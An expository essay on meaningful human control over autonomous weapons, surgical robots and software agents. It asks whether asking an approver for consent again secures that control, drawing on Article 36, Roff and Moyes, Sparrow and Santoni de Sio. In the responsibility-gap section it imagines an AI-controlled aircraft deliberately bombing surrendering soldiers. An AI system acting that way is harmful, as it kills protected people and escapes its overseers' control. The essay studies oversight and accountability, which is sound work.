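# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and whether asking for consent again can secure it

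## What meaningful human control and re-consent mean

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, keep real authority over what autonomous systems do. Campaigners brought the phrase into the international debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and researchers have since applied it to automated driving, medical software and drones. People still disagree about what makes control "meaningful". One obvious way to secure such control is to have the system stop and ask a person before it does anything serious.

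The Altius, a drone from the American defence company Anduril, reportedly works this way. It can recognise and track targets by itself, and it is technically capable of flying a whole mission, including the strike. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has found a possible target. The drone cannot strike without what the article calls "explicit operator consent". This account relies on the company's own description, and Anduril has also marketed the Altius with a looser arrangement, in which the operator only supervises and can step in.

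### The basic terms

An autonomous system is one that, once activated, can choose and carry out actions without further human input. This definition depends on what the system can do, so the Altius qualifies even when an operator makes the final decision. The Pentagon similarly defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Just Security points out that militaries also field weapons as semi-autonomous purely because of policy, when the hardware could operate with more autonomy.

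Prior authorisation is permission, given before the system acts, for a stated range of future actions. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires these weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area that fit the commander's intentions.

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a surgical robot still at the preclinical stage, sews severed ends of intestine back together. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in an experiment on four pigs, it spaced and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* describes a surgeon's approval of the plan as the only human input STAR needs. According to *Progress in tension-relieving suturing surgery*, the robot also stays in communication with the surgeon to adapt when tissue shifts during the operation.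 If the shift means the stitches must go somewhere else, it is unclear whether the surgeon's first approval still covers them.

A re-consent request is one way to handle that doubt. The system pauses, asks an authorised person (the approver) to approve an action that prior authorisation does not clearly cover, and acts only if they say yes. The condition that makes it ask is the trigger. Just Security describes a military case where a trigger might apply. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. American policy leaves it unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for the individual tanks. A re-consent request would leave that decision to the brigade instead of the software.

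In a veto arrangement the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it in time. A re-consent request can look identical on a screen, with the same two buttons.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on autonomous weapons classifies them by where the person stands relative to the "loop" of decision and action. The usual definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input or interaction.

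The Pentagon's categories only roughly match these. Just Security equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones. But a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, which leaves the weapon to select some targets within the group. The American term "autonomous weapon system" also covers both human-supervised weapons and those with nobody on the loop, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of US policy, so calling a weapon "autonomous" does not establish whether anyone is supervising it.

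A person's position in the loop does not determine how much control that person has, as Human Rights Watch recognised from the start. Its category of "fully autonomous weapons" includes some with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. *Losing Humanity* quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, on the same point. He favoured autonomous weapons with a human override, but thought the oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement".

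### A yes beforehand or a no in time

An older engineering scale is more precise about the step from asking to announcing. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed what came to be known as levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave no guidance for designing systems; Sheridan replies in the textbook that the original report was never meant to provide any.

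The 1978 scale usually appears in print with ten levels. A version that Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, published for air traffic controllers has nine. It starts with a computer that offers no help and ends with one that acts and ignores the human. The levels in the middle separate a re-consent request from a veto arrangement:

| Arrangement | Level in Sheridan's 2014 version | Nearest loop term | If nobody answers |
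|---|---|---|---|
| Re-consent request | 5: the computer acts if and when the human approves | In the loop | Nothing happens |
| Veto arrangement | 6: the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts | On the loop | The action goes ahead |
| Action without asking | 7 to 9: the computer acts, then informs the human always, on request or never | Out of the loop, unless someone can still interrupt | The action has already gone ahead |

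("On the loop" is the broader term, since it also covers an operator who can break off an attack already under way.)

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the system does when no answer comes in time. Suppose a system proposes 100 actions a day, 5 of them mistaken, and a busy approver reviews only 60. If the mistakes are evenly spread, the 40 unanswered proposals contain 2 bad actions and 38 good ones. A level 5 system carries out none of the 40, so 38 useful actions are lost, while a level 6 system carries out all of them, including the 2 mistakes. With these invented figures, level 5 is the better choice whenever a mistaken action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed good one, which is easier to believe of a missile than of a calendar invitation.

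The calculation assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true. Sheridan imagines an air traffic controller whose software warns of a developing collision. The controller must drop some unrelated task, understand the situation, decide what to do, and contact the aircraft, and there may not be time. Sheridan thinks automation should take over, at least to gain time, when a person must act within a well-defined window and may miss it, though he doubts that designers can define such situations well.

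The scale also doesn't measure how well the approver understands the proposal. Studying a target for ten minutes before approving it and clicking "yes" by reflex both count as level 5.

### How "meaningful" entered the debate

The word "meaningful" was meant to fill a similar gap. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons control, hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April 2013. It published a paper on British policy the same day, according to its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

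Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared two official statements. A minister had told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without referring to any higher human authority. This would be legal, according to the note, if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war, which was expected to be very hard to achieve.

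Article 36 replied that a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing, because a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and outlined three requirements for such control: information, a positive human action and accountability. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) told members of Parliament that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

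The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than a shared understanding of it. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether the control was over weapon systems, their critical functions or single attacks. Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Heather Roff, who developed the idea with Article 36's Richard Moyes, recalls in *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table.

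Roff and Moyes (2016), in their briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a shared definition. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense.

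In a 2024 essay, Roff goes further and argues that control consists of the rules and processes by which people authorise force and delegate authority. Roff considers the picture of a person at a button a misunderstanding, because control never required someone to push a button for every engagement. If that is right, good prior authorisation might provide meaningful human control without any later request for consent, and such a request might add little where the rules behind it are bad.

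*Meaningful human control*, a short encyclopedia entry by Zgonnikov and Siebert, lists non-military work on automated driving, medical decision support and unmanned aircraft. Much of this work builds on a 2018 philosophical account in which control depends on whether a system responds to human reasons and whether its actions trace back to a responsible person. The same problem arises with surgical robots and software agents (programs that do tasks such as booking or buying for a user), but the literature often describes it in other terms. The papers on the surgical robot STAR use the terms approval and supervision. For software agents, *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls for user authorisation that is explicit, task-specific and revocable, with extra confirmation for high-risk actions.

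### Where "re-consent" comes from

The term "re-consent" comes from medical research. People who join a long-running study consent to it as it is at the time, but studies change. According to *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, researchers may have to ask again if they make major changes to the protocol, take up an unrelated condition, or start sequencing participants' whole genomes. They need not ask again for minor changes that bring no perceived extra risk, or when the burden of asking would be out of proportion to the risk. Re-consent can also make up for a poor first request. A British study of ageing went back to its participants because the original consent had not adequately explained the use of their samples and data.

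At least some trials do not treat silence as consent. Under the protocol of the *Emirates Heart Health Project (EHHP)*, a trial of diet and exercise coaching, a change that adds risk goes first to an ethics committee and then to the participants, who must sign a revised form. Anyone who refuses to sign leaves the trial. For children's trials that use AI, *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* proposes that researchers ask for consent again when an update or retraining meaningfully alters the risks, or when they find that the model works less well for some groups of participants.

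Writers on software have begun to use the word in a different sense. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a protocol by which one software agent consents to the terms of another agent's service. That consent can lapse when the terms change, when the service's capabilities change, or on any change at all, and re-consent must then follow. In the core of the protocol, the calling agent reads the new terms and gives the new consent, so the whole cycle can run without a human.

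The weapons literature mostly uses the terms authorisation, approval, delegation, override and veto. The closest phrase to the medical term is "operator consent" in Just Security's account of the Altius, where it means an operator's permission to strike someone else.

### Whose permission

In medicine, the person who consents usually bears the risk, whereas the person who approves a drone strike bears very little of it. The word "consent" can hide this difference because it may mean either the approver's authorisation or the agreement of the people affected.

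Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, separates the two with an example. A software agent acting for a user, Alice, is about to post a photograph of her with friends. Alice may have already agreed, but her friends have not, and their privacy is also at stake. Singh holds that, ideally, anyone whom an action may harm should consent to it.

Few systems could meet that standard. An automated car cannot ask each pedestrian for consent, and nobody proposes asking the people under a drone. Even medical research falls short, since a genetic finding about one participant can affect relatives who never consented. The Emirates protocol does keep the two permissions separate, because a committee authorises the change and participants consent to it. A re-consent request from an autonomous system normally obtains only the approver's authorisation. Any protection for other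 people must come from the law and the approver's duty to consider them.

A re-consent request made before the action guarantees only part of what meaningful human control demands. It rules out a machine that acts wholly alone, but not Roff and Moyes's other case, a person who presses the button on cue. Some years ago Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that locked users out whenever the terms of service changed, until they accepted the new version. Its records could show exactly who had accepted what, and when, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the page. People tend to pay little attention to terms of service, and an officer deciding on a strike may well look more carefully. But if approvers in general behave like those users, a re-consent request gives them only the appearance of control.

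## Deciding what human control is for

Careless consent can serve one purpose and be useless for another. A user who hastily accepts new terms of service leaves a record but catches no mistakes in the terms. Anyone who designs or judges a re-consent request therefore needs to decide first what the control is for. Writers on autonomous weapons mostly have four purposes in mind: preventing errors and unlawful acts, keeping someone responsible, respecting the people affected, and leaving room for a person to refuse an order or show mercy.

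### Preventing errors and unlawful acts

Many supporters of meaningful human control defend it as a safety measure. In *Programmed to Obey*, a law review article on autonomous weapons, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) call this argument instrumental. It holds that a person in control should prevent malfunctions and unpredictable outcomes, and so improve compliance with the law. On this view, a human approver is worth having only if the results improve.

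Whether approval requests are worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the approver catches and how many sound actions the approver wrongly refuses. Suppose a system proposes 100 actions, 5 of them mistaken, and the approver answers every request. An approver who catches 60% of the mistakes and wrongly refuses 5% of the sound actions will stop 3 mistakes and block about 5 sound actions. That is worthwhile if a mistake does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as blocking a sound action. If the system improves until only 1 action in 100 is mistaken, the same approver stops 0.6 mistakes on average and still blocks about 5 sound actions. A mistake must then do more than about 8 times as much harm for the requests to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but requests become harder to justify whenever the system improves and the approver doesn't.

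Some approvers cannot catch mistakes. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. An experienced pathologist could check each diagnosis, but the program is for places that don't have one, and with an expert beside every machine "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Matthias thinks human supervision is also impossible when the machine has better information than its operator, as with radar-based flight control, or works too fast, as with software that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. A re-consent request avoids the problem of speed because the system waits, but it helps with the problem of information only if the approver can learn something the system doesn't know.

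### The responsibility gap

Matthias's main concern was a different one. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer, though no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Matthias argues that machines that learn will produce such gaps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
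2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control. If the machine behaves as the manual specifies, the operator answers for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because the machine learns by trial and error.
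4. For some of its actions, then, nobody has enough control to bear the responsibility fairly.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the program had changed since delivery in ways no one could foresee. Matthias does not want to ban such machines and thinks it unrealistic to do without them. He concludes that moral practice and the law will have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

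Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a philosophy paper with the same title as Article 36's, applied the argument to war and drew a harsher conclusion. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

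Sparrow rules out blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer is responsible for an artillery shell that lands off target, but not for the actions of a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence those actions without determining them. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. But a machine like that would be a moral person whose death in battle mattered as much as a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it instead of a soldier.

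Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. On this view, using such weapons is wrong because either no one answers for the victims' deaths or an officer is punished for something the officer could not control. Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to be held responsible themselves.

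Much here depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow means more by it than acting without further human input, and accepts that a weapon that merely pursues a target by itself raises no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. The gap arises only when a machine acts on something like its own ends, and Sparrow doesn't say exactly when a machine reaches that point.

Sparrow considers human approval as a solution. The manager of a US Army robotics programme had insisted that a person would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow grants that such a rule would avoid the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but doubts it would last, since combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and any country that drops the rule gains an advantage. Part of the problem remains even while the rule holds. Sparrow imagines a fighter pilot whose display uses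 artificial intelligence to label other aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot fires because of a wrong label, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. It is equally unclear whether an approver is responsible if they have only the system's own description of a target.

### Commanders, signatures and tolerable gaps

One group of critics thinks Sparrow let the commander off too easily. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control, but argues that commanders have more control than Sparrow allows. On Himmelreich's definition, a person controls an outcome *x* if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations:

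- if the person gives the order, *x* occurs;
- if the person does not give it, *x* does not occur.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, then loses contact with it, and the weapon bombs a particular target. The commander controlled whether there was any risk of a bombing, but did not control this one, because in a similar situation the weapon might have bombed another target or none. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer has no control over which victim dies but is still plainly responsible.

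Someone with good intentions may be blameless but still has this responsibility. In another of Himmelreich's cases, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers after an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The team's head may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible, though it establishes less than Sparrow wanted. Himmelreich's commander controls whether the weapon goes out and "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", which is little more than controlling whether to deploy it. Himmelreich leaves open when a commander also deserves blame, and how improbable a disaster can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took.

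If a system reliably waits for a yes to its re-consent request, the approver's answer determines whether the target is hit. By Himmelreich's definition, the approver therefore controls that particular strike, while the commander who only sent the weapon out does not. However, responsibility also traditionally requires knowledge. An approver who sees a marker on a map and presses "yes" has full control over the strike but almost no idea what it will do, and may be blamed for the machine's error.

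Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer for everything done in war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing volunteer to accept a "blank check" for whatever the robots do. This deals with part of Sparrow's worry about fairness, since that person has agreed to risk punishment, but it doesn't affect how carefully anyone chooses the targets. It also requires only one signature, given before the mission, so it provides no reason for the system to stop and ask later.

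Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's responsibility gap but defend a smaller one. They think Sparrow draws the wrong lesson from child soldiers. Nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who hands a dangerous task to an almost competent agent is negligent, like someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home. People who deploy a nearly autonomous robot are negligent in the same way.

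Simpson and Müller think we can accept that sometimes nobody is to blame for deaths caused by military robots. They compare the robots to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, called its tolerance level, and inspectors check it. If it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, the deaths are no one's fault, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. For military robots, regulators would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the set conditions of use. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame. If they all did their jobs, the robots might still kill, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and no one would be to blame.

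Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using robots in war. The robots must put the other side's non-combatants at less risk than a human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. If this is right, people can assign responsibility properly by setting clear duties before deployment, and requiring human approval before every strike is only one option among several. Such approval would be more useful to someone who wants to trace each act to a person who understood it, but that is a stricter demand than Simpson and Müller make.

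### Respecting the people affected

We mostly assign responsibility after a death, while the dignity argument is about how the person dies. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force on its own. Asaro wants a human to determine "in each and every case" that the force is morally and legally legitimate, because justice depends on human judgement and nobody can delegate it to an automated process (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky).

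Other versions focus on the victim. Heyns (2017), a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a person facing an autonomous weapon becomes "an object that has to be destroyed". That person cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, or even hope that it will play a role, because they face a machine.

The obvious objection is that many people already die this way. An officer who launches a missile at a set of coordinates never sees the victims, who cannot appeal to anyone. Shany and Shereshevsky, who want human control, admit this problem. They find it unclear how a soldier who carries out a lawful strike differs from the people who programmed and deployed a machine to do the same. The difference is even harder to identify when the soldier relies on coordinates from a remote command centre, which may have used artificial intelligence to find them.

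Sparrow also faced this objection after arguing in a later paper that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to convey respect for the enemy. A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the distinction illusory. Sharkey (2018) agrees that other weapons also compromise human dignity, considers dignity an ambiguous concept, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone.

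A defender can accept the comparison and also condemn some of the older weapons. Sparrow's 2007 paper condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, which it argues shows contempt for the victims. On this account, respect requires someone to decide about each person individually and be ready to give the relatives a reason.

If respect means that, the objection does not defeat the dignity argument, but it shows that a human decision somewhere in the process isn't enough. Asaro asks the approver to study the evidence about one person and judge whether an attack is legitimate. Someone who only confirms coordinates treats the target no better than the missile officer does. A re-consent request can lead to either kind of approval, depending on what information and how much time the approver gets.

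### Room for refusal and mercy

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he did not, "partly because of that detail about the trousers". The philosopher Michael Walzer discussed this and similar stories in a book on the ethics of war, and Shany and Shereshevsky build their argument on them.

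Shany and Shereshevsky start from the undisputed point that the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. A person can therefore always decide against killing, out of compassion or on a whim. An autonomous weapon without human control would remove that decision, and could bring "the full extent of permissible force, all the time, against all legitimate targets". They think this would harm the dignity of people on both sides, because soldiers would lose the chance to act as more than instruments of the war and their targets would lose any hope that someone might spare them.

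The argument is meant to withstand the hardest objection to human control, that machines may eventually break the law less often than people do. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion. If machines make fewer such errors, insisting on human control seems to let more innocent people die.

Simpson and Müller strengthen the objection with an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy removes the risk for half of them and cuts it to 1 in a million for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths. The policy makes everyone safer, though it leaves the risk unequal. Reliable military robots would similarly remove the danger to one side's soldiers and reduce it for the other side's civilians, who would then have good reason to prefer the robots.

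Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that the machines obey the law at least as well as humans. They argue that human choice still has a value of its own, which better compliance has to outweigh. They concede that better compliance sometimes could outweigh it, if the machines "dramatically" outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering. They also concede that their argument would weaken if a machine could imitate human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

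This shows that control can be worth something even when it doesn't reduce errors, but not how much it is worth. Suppose human troops would spare 30 enemy soldiers whom the machines would lawfully kill, but would also unlawfully kill 10 civilians whom the machines would not. Shany and Shereshevsky give no way to weigh the soldiers' lives against the civilians' lives, and the civilians could fairly ask why they should die so that combatants can be shown mercy.

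The claim that a machine would use all the force the law permits is also weaker than it looks, because a commander can set narrower limits. For example, the commander can restrict it to attacking vehicles that are firing, even where the law would allow attacks on parked ones. The machine would not have to imitate human feeling to follow such limits. They would preserve a good deal of restraint, though not the last-minute change of heart that saved the man with the trousers.

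Their argument supports re-consent requests much better than it supports handing the whole job back to soldiers. If the machine proposes only lawful targets and the approver can only accept or refuse, an angry or frightened approver cannot add unlawful attacks, so the objection that humans commit more war crimes no longer applies. This arrangement keeps the machine's accuracy and lets the approver show mercy, though a refused or delayed strike may leave an attacker free to kill someone else.

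Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is weak because they require so little of the approver. They focus on the "formal ability to choose", which they say soldiers keep even if they feel compelled to follow a machine's recommendation. By that standard, an approver who could refuse but has said yes ten thousand times in a row is still exercising choice. Roff and Moyes would say that someone who presses the button on cue is not in control. Shany and Shereshevsky's own prediction also counts against the low standard, since force stays selective only if people sometimes refuse, and a target has little hope of mercy from someone who never does. Orwell held his fire because of something he saw, and a request that shows only coordinates leaves out whatever might have led the approver to refuse.

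It also matters who receives the request. A soldier can refuse a commander's order, but if the system sends the request to the commander who launched the mission, no second person can object.

The table sets out what a yes before the act can do for each purpose, assuming that the system reliably waits for it.

| Purpose | Would a yes before the act serve it? | What else would it take? |
|---|---|---|
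| Preventing errors and unlawful acts | Only if the approver catches mistakes without refusing too many sound actions | Enough time, and information that does not come from the system itself |
| Keeping someone responsible | In part: the approver controls the particular act | An approver who understands what the yes will do, and clear duties for designers, regulators and commanders |
| Respecting the people affected | Only if the approver makes a judgement about the person concerned | Evidence about that person, and an obligation to consider it |
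| Leaving room for refusal or mercy | Yes in form; in practice only if approvers sometimes refuse | A view of the situation, freedom to refuse without penalty, and preferably an approver who did not order the mission |

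## Choosing a definition of meaningful human control

Once designers have settled what control is for, they need a standard for judging whether they have achieved it. Campaigners and policy analysts have mostly written such standards as lists of conditions that focus on the person who authorises an attack. An influential philosophical account from 2018 instead covers the whole arrangement of people and machines. A person who approves a request can have meaningful control by one of these standards but not by another.

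### Lists of conditions

In its 2013 paper, Article 36 asked for information, a positive human action and accountability in each attack. The operator and the people who plan the attack need to know about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, what the mission should achieve, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A person must also do something to start the attack, which seems to rule out a veto arrangement, since silence is not an action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must then answer for the outcome.

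Roff and Moyes (2016) added conditions on the technology. On their account, people have more control over a system when:

- the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- the user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- a person acts in time, and there is some way to intervene in time;
- people are accountable for the result to a certain standard.

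Roff and Moyes call a system transparent if an operator can find out what goals and reasoning led it to act. A reliable system should also fail gracefully. Their condition about intervention is looser than it sounds, because they allow another machine to intervene when humans are too slow.

Timing matters because information goes out of date. Article 36 (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, points out that people enter and leave an area and that a commander's intentions can change after an attack begins. In equally complex environments, a system that operates over a larger area or for longer is therefore under less control. This is a good argument for asking for consent again, since it lets someone decide on current information if the request includes it.

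Roff and Moyes also want a person to exercise control at the lowest level where the law calls for human judgement, so a general's order to begin an operation is not enough. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) similarly calls for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Roff and Moyes worry that autonomy will broaden what counts as an "attack". If a weapon strikes scattered targets for a week and its commander calls all of it one attack, a single decision covers strikes that would once have needed many. Roff later remarked that control never required a button for every engagement, which is compatible with requiring control over each attack because one attack can include many shots at several targets. But Roff and Moyes do not settle how far apart those targets may be or how long an attack may last, so two people could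 accept their definition and still disagree about how often a weapon must request approval.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) thought some lists of requirements called for more control than soldiers have ever had. Their main example came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group that wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of calling off an attack quickly. Soldiers who fired catapults had no such awareness and couldn't stop a rock once they had launched it. Horowitz and Scharre argue that if most of military history fails a definition, it can't identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

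They started from existing practice instead. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to see it. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge and judges whether the shot is lawful. They contrast this with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If a weapon fires at each press, a human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. Their definition has three components:

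- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Proper design, testing and training give operators effective control over the weapon.

Several people can share the work. A pilot who bombs a target that others selected is responsible for releasing the bomb, and the others are responsible for selecting the target.

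Existing practice is a questionable standard, though. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or aircraft without someone pressing a button for each target, and Horowitz and Scharre consider the people who activate and supervise them to be in control. Yet their real-world example of an accountability gap comes from air defence. In 2003, the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. They also leave open who must exercise control, which could be the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or even the designer.

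### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, first ask when a person controls their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. They take their answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has ordinary causes. For Fischer and Ravizza, responsibility depends on whether the person has "guidance control", which in turn depends on the process in the person that leads to the action. They call this process the mechanism and set two conditions for it.

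The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it must enable the person to recognise strong reasons to act or not to act, and bring them to do the right thing. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street and know that they ought to help, but be unable to go outside. They lack guidance control because their phobia prevents them from acting on a reason they fully recognise.

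The mechanism must also be the person's own. The person has to see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those choices, and they need proper evidence for both beliefs. Brainwashed people fail this condition even if they respond to reasons very well, because the reasons are someone else's. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the condition and can't shift responsibility for the result to the coin.

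These conditions concern what the mechanism is disposed to do, and they do not require that the person could have stepped in and changed the result. The theory therefore suits autonomous systems, where often nobody can step in.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. Their version of responsiveness to reasons, the tracking condition, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the final effect.

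They explain "respond" with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if their belief follows the truth, so that they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose that a commander wants a weapon to attack a target unless children are present. To track the commander's reasons, the weapon must satisfy two conditionals:

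- if children were present, it would hold its fire;
- if no children were present and the other reasons for the attack still held, it would attack.

A good record doesn't establish either of these. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies very well by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A probabilistic system can still meet the tracking condition, but someone has to decide how reliable it needs to be.

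Ownership becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers already use the idea of tracing for drunk drivers, who may be incapable of controlling the car at the time of the crash but are responsible for having chosen to drink. With a complex machine, the earlier choice may belong to someone else. A pilot ought to check in advance that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will allow a proper response in an emergency, but has to rely on the engineers and inspectors who worked on it. If the pilot did everything right, responsibility for a crash may trace back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require at least one person, among all those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who is in a position to understand both:

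- what the system can do, and what effects its use may have in the world;
- that others may legitimately hold those effects against them.

The same person has to meet both requirements. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes how a car with a self-driving mode can fail this test. The manufacturer knows the car's limits but shifts responsibility to drivers by having them accept terms and conditions. The drivers know they are responsible but badly overestimate the car. This leaves a responsibility gap because neither of them meets both requirements. An approver who signs for decisions without knowing how the system goes wrong is in the same position as the drivers.

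### Buttons and distant designers

Anyone who presses a button helps cause what follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why this may not amount to control. The person may be unable to affect the steps that matter most morally, for example because software has already chosen the target. They may also have too little information or no real options, be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do.

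An approver who says yes to every request regardless of its contents does nothing to make the system respond to reasons, as the tracking condition requires. The system would behave in exactly the same way if every request were approved automatically. A designer who worked on the system years earlier may do much more to make it respond to reasons. A car designed to slow down near schools responds to its designer's reasons every time it passes one. Road planners can also contribute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane and never meets any.

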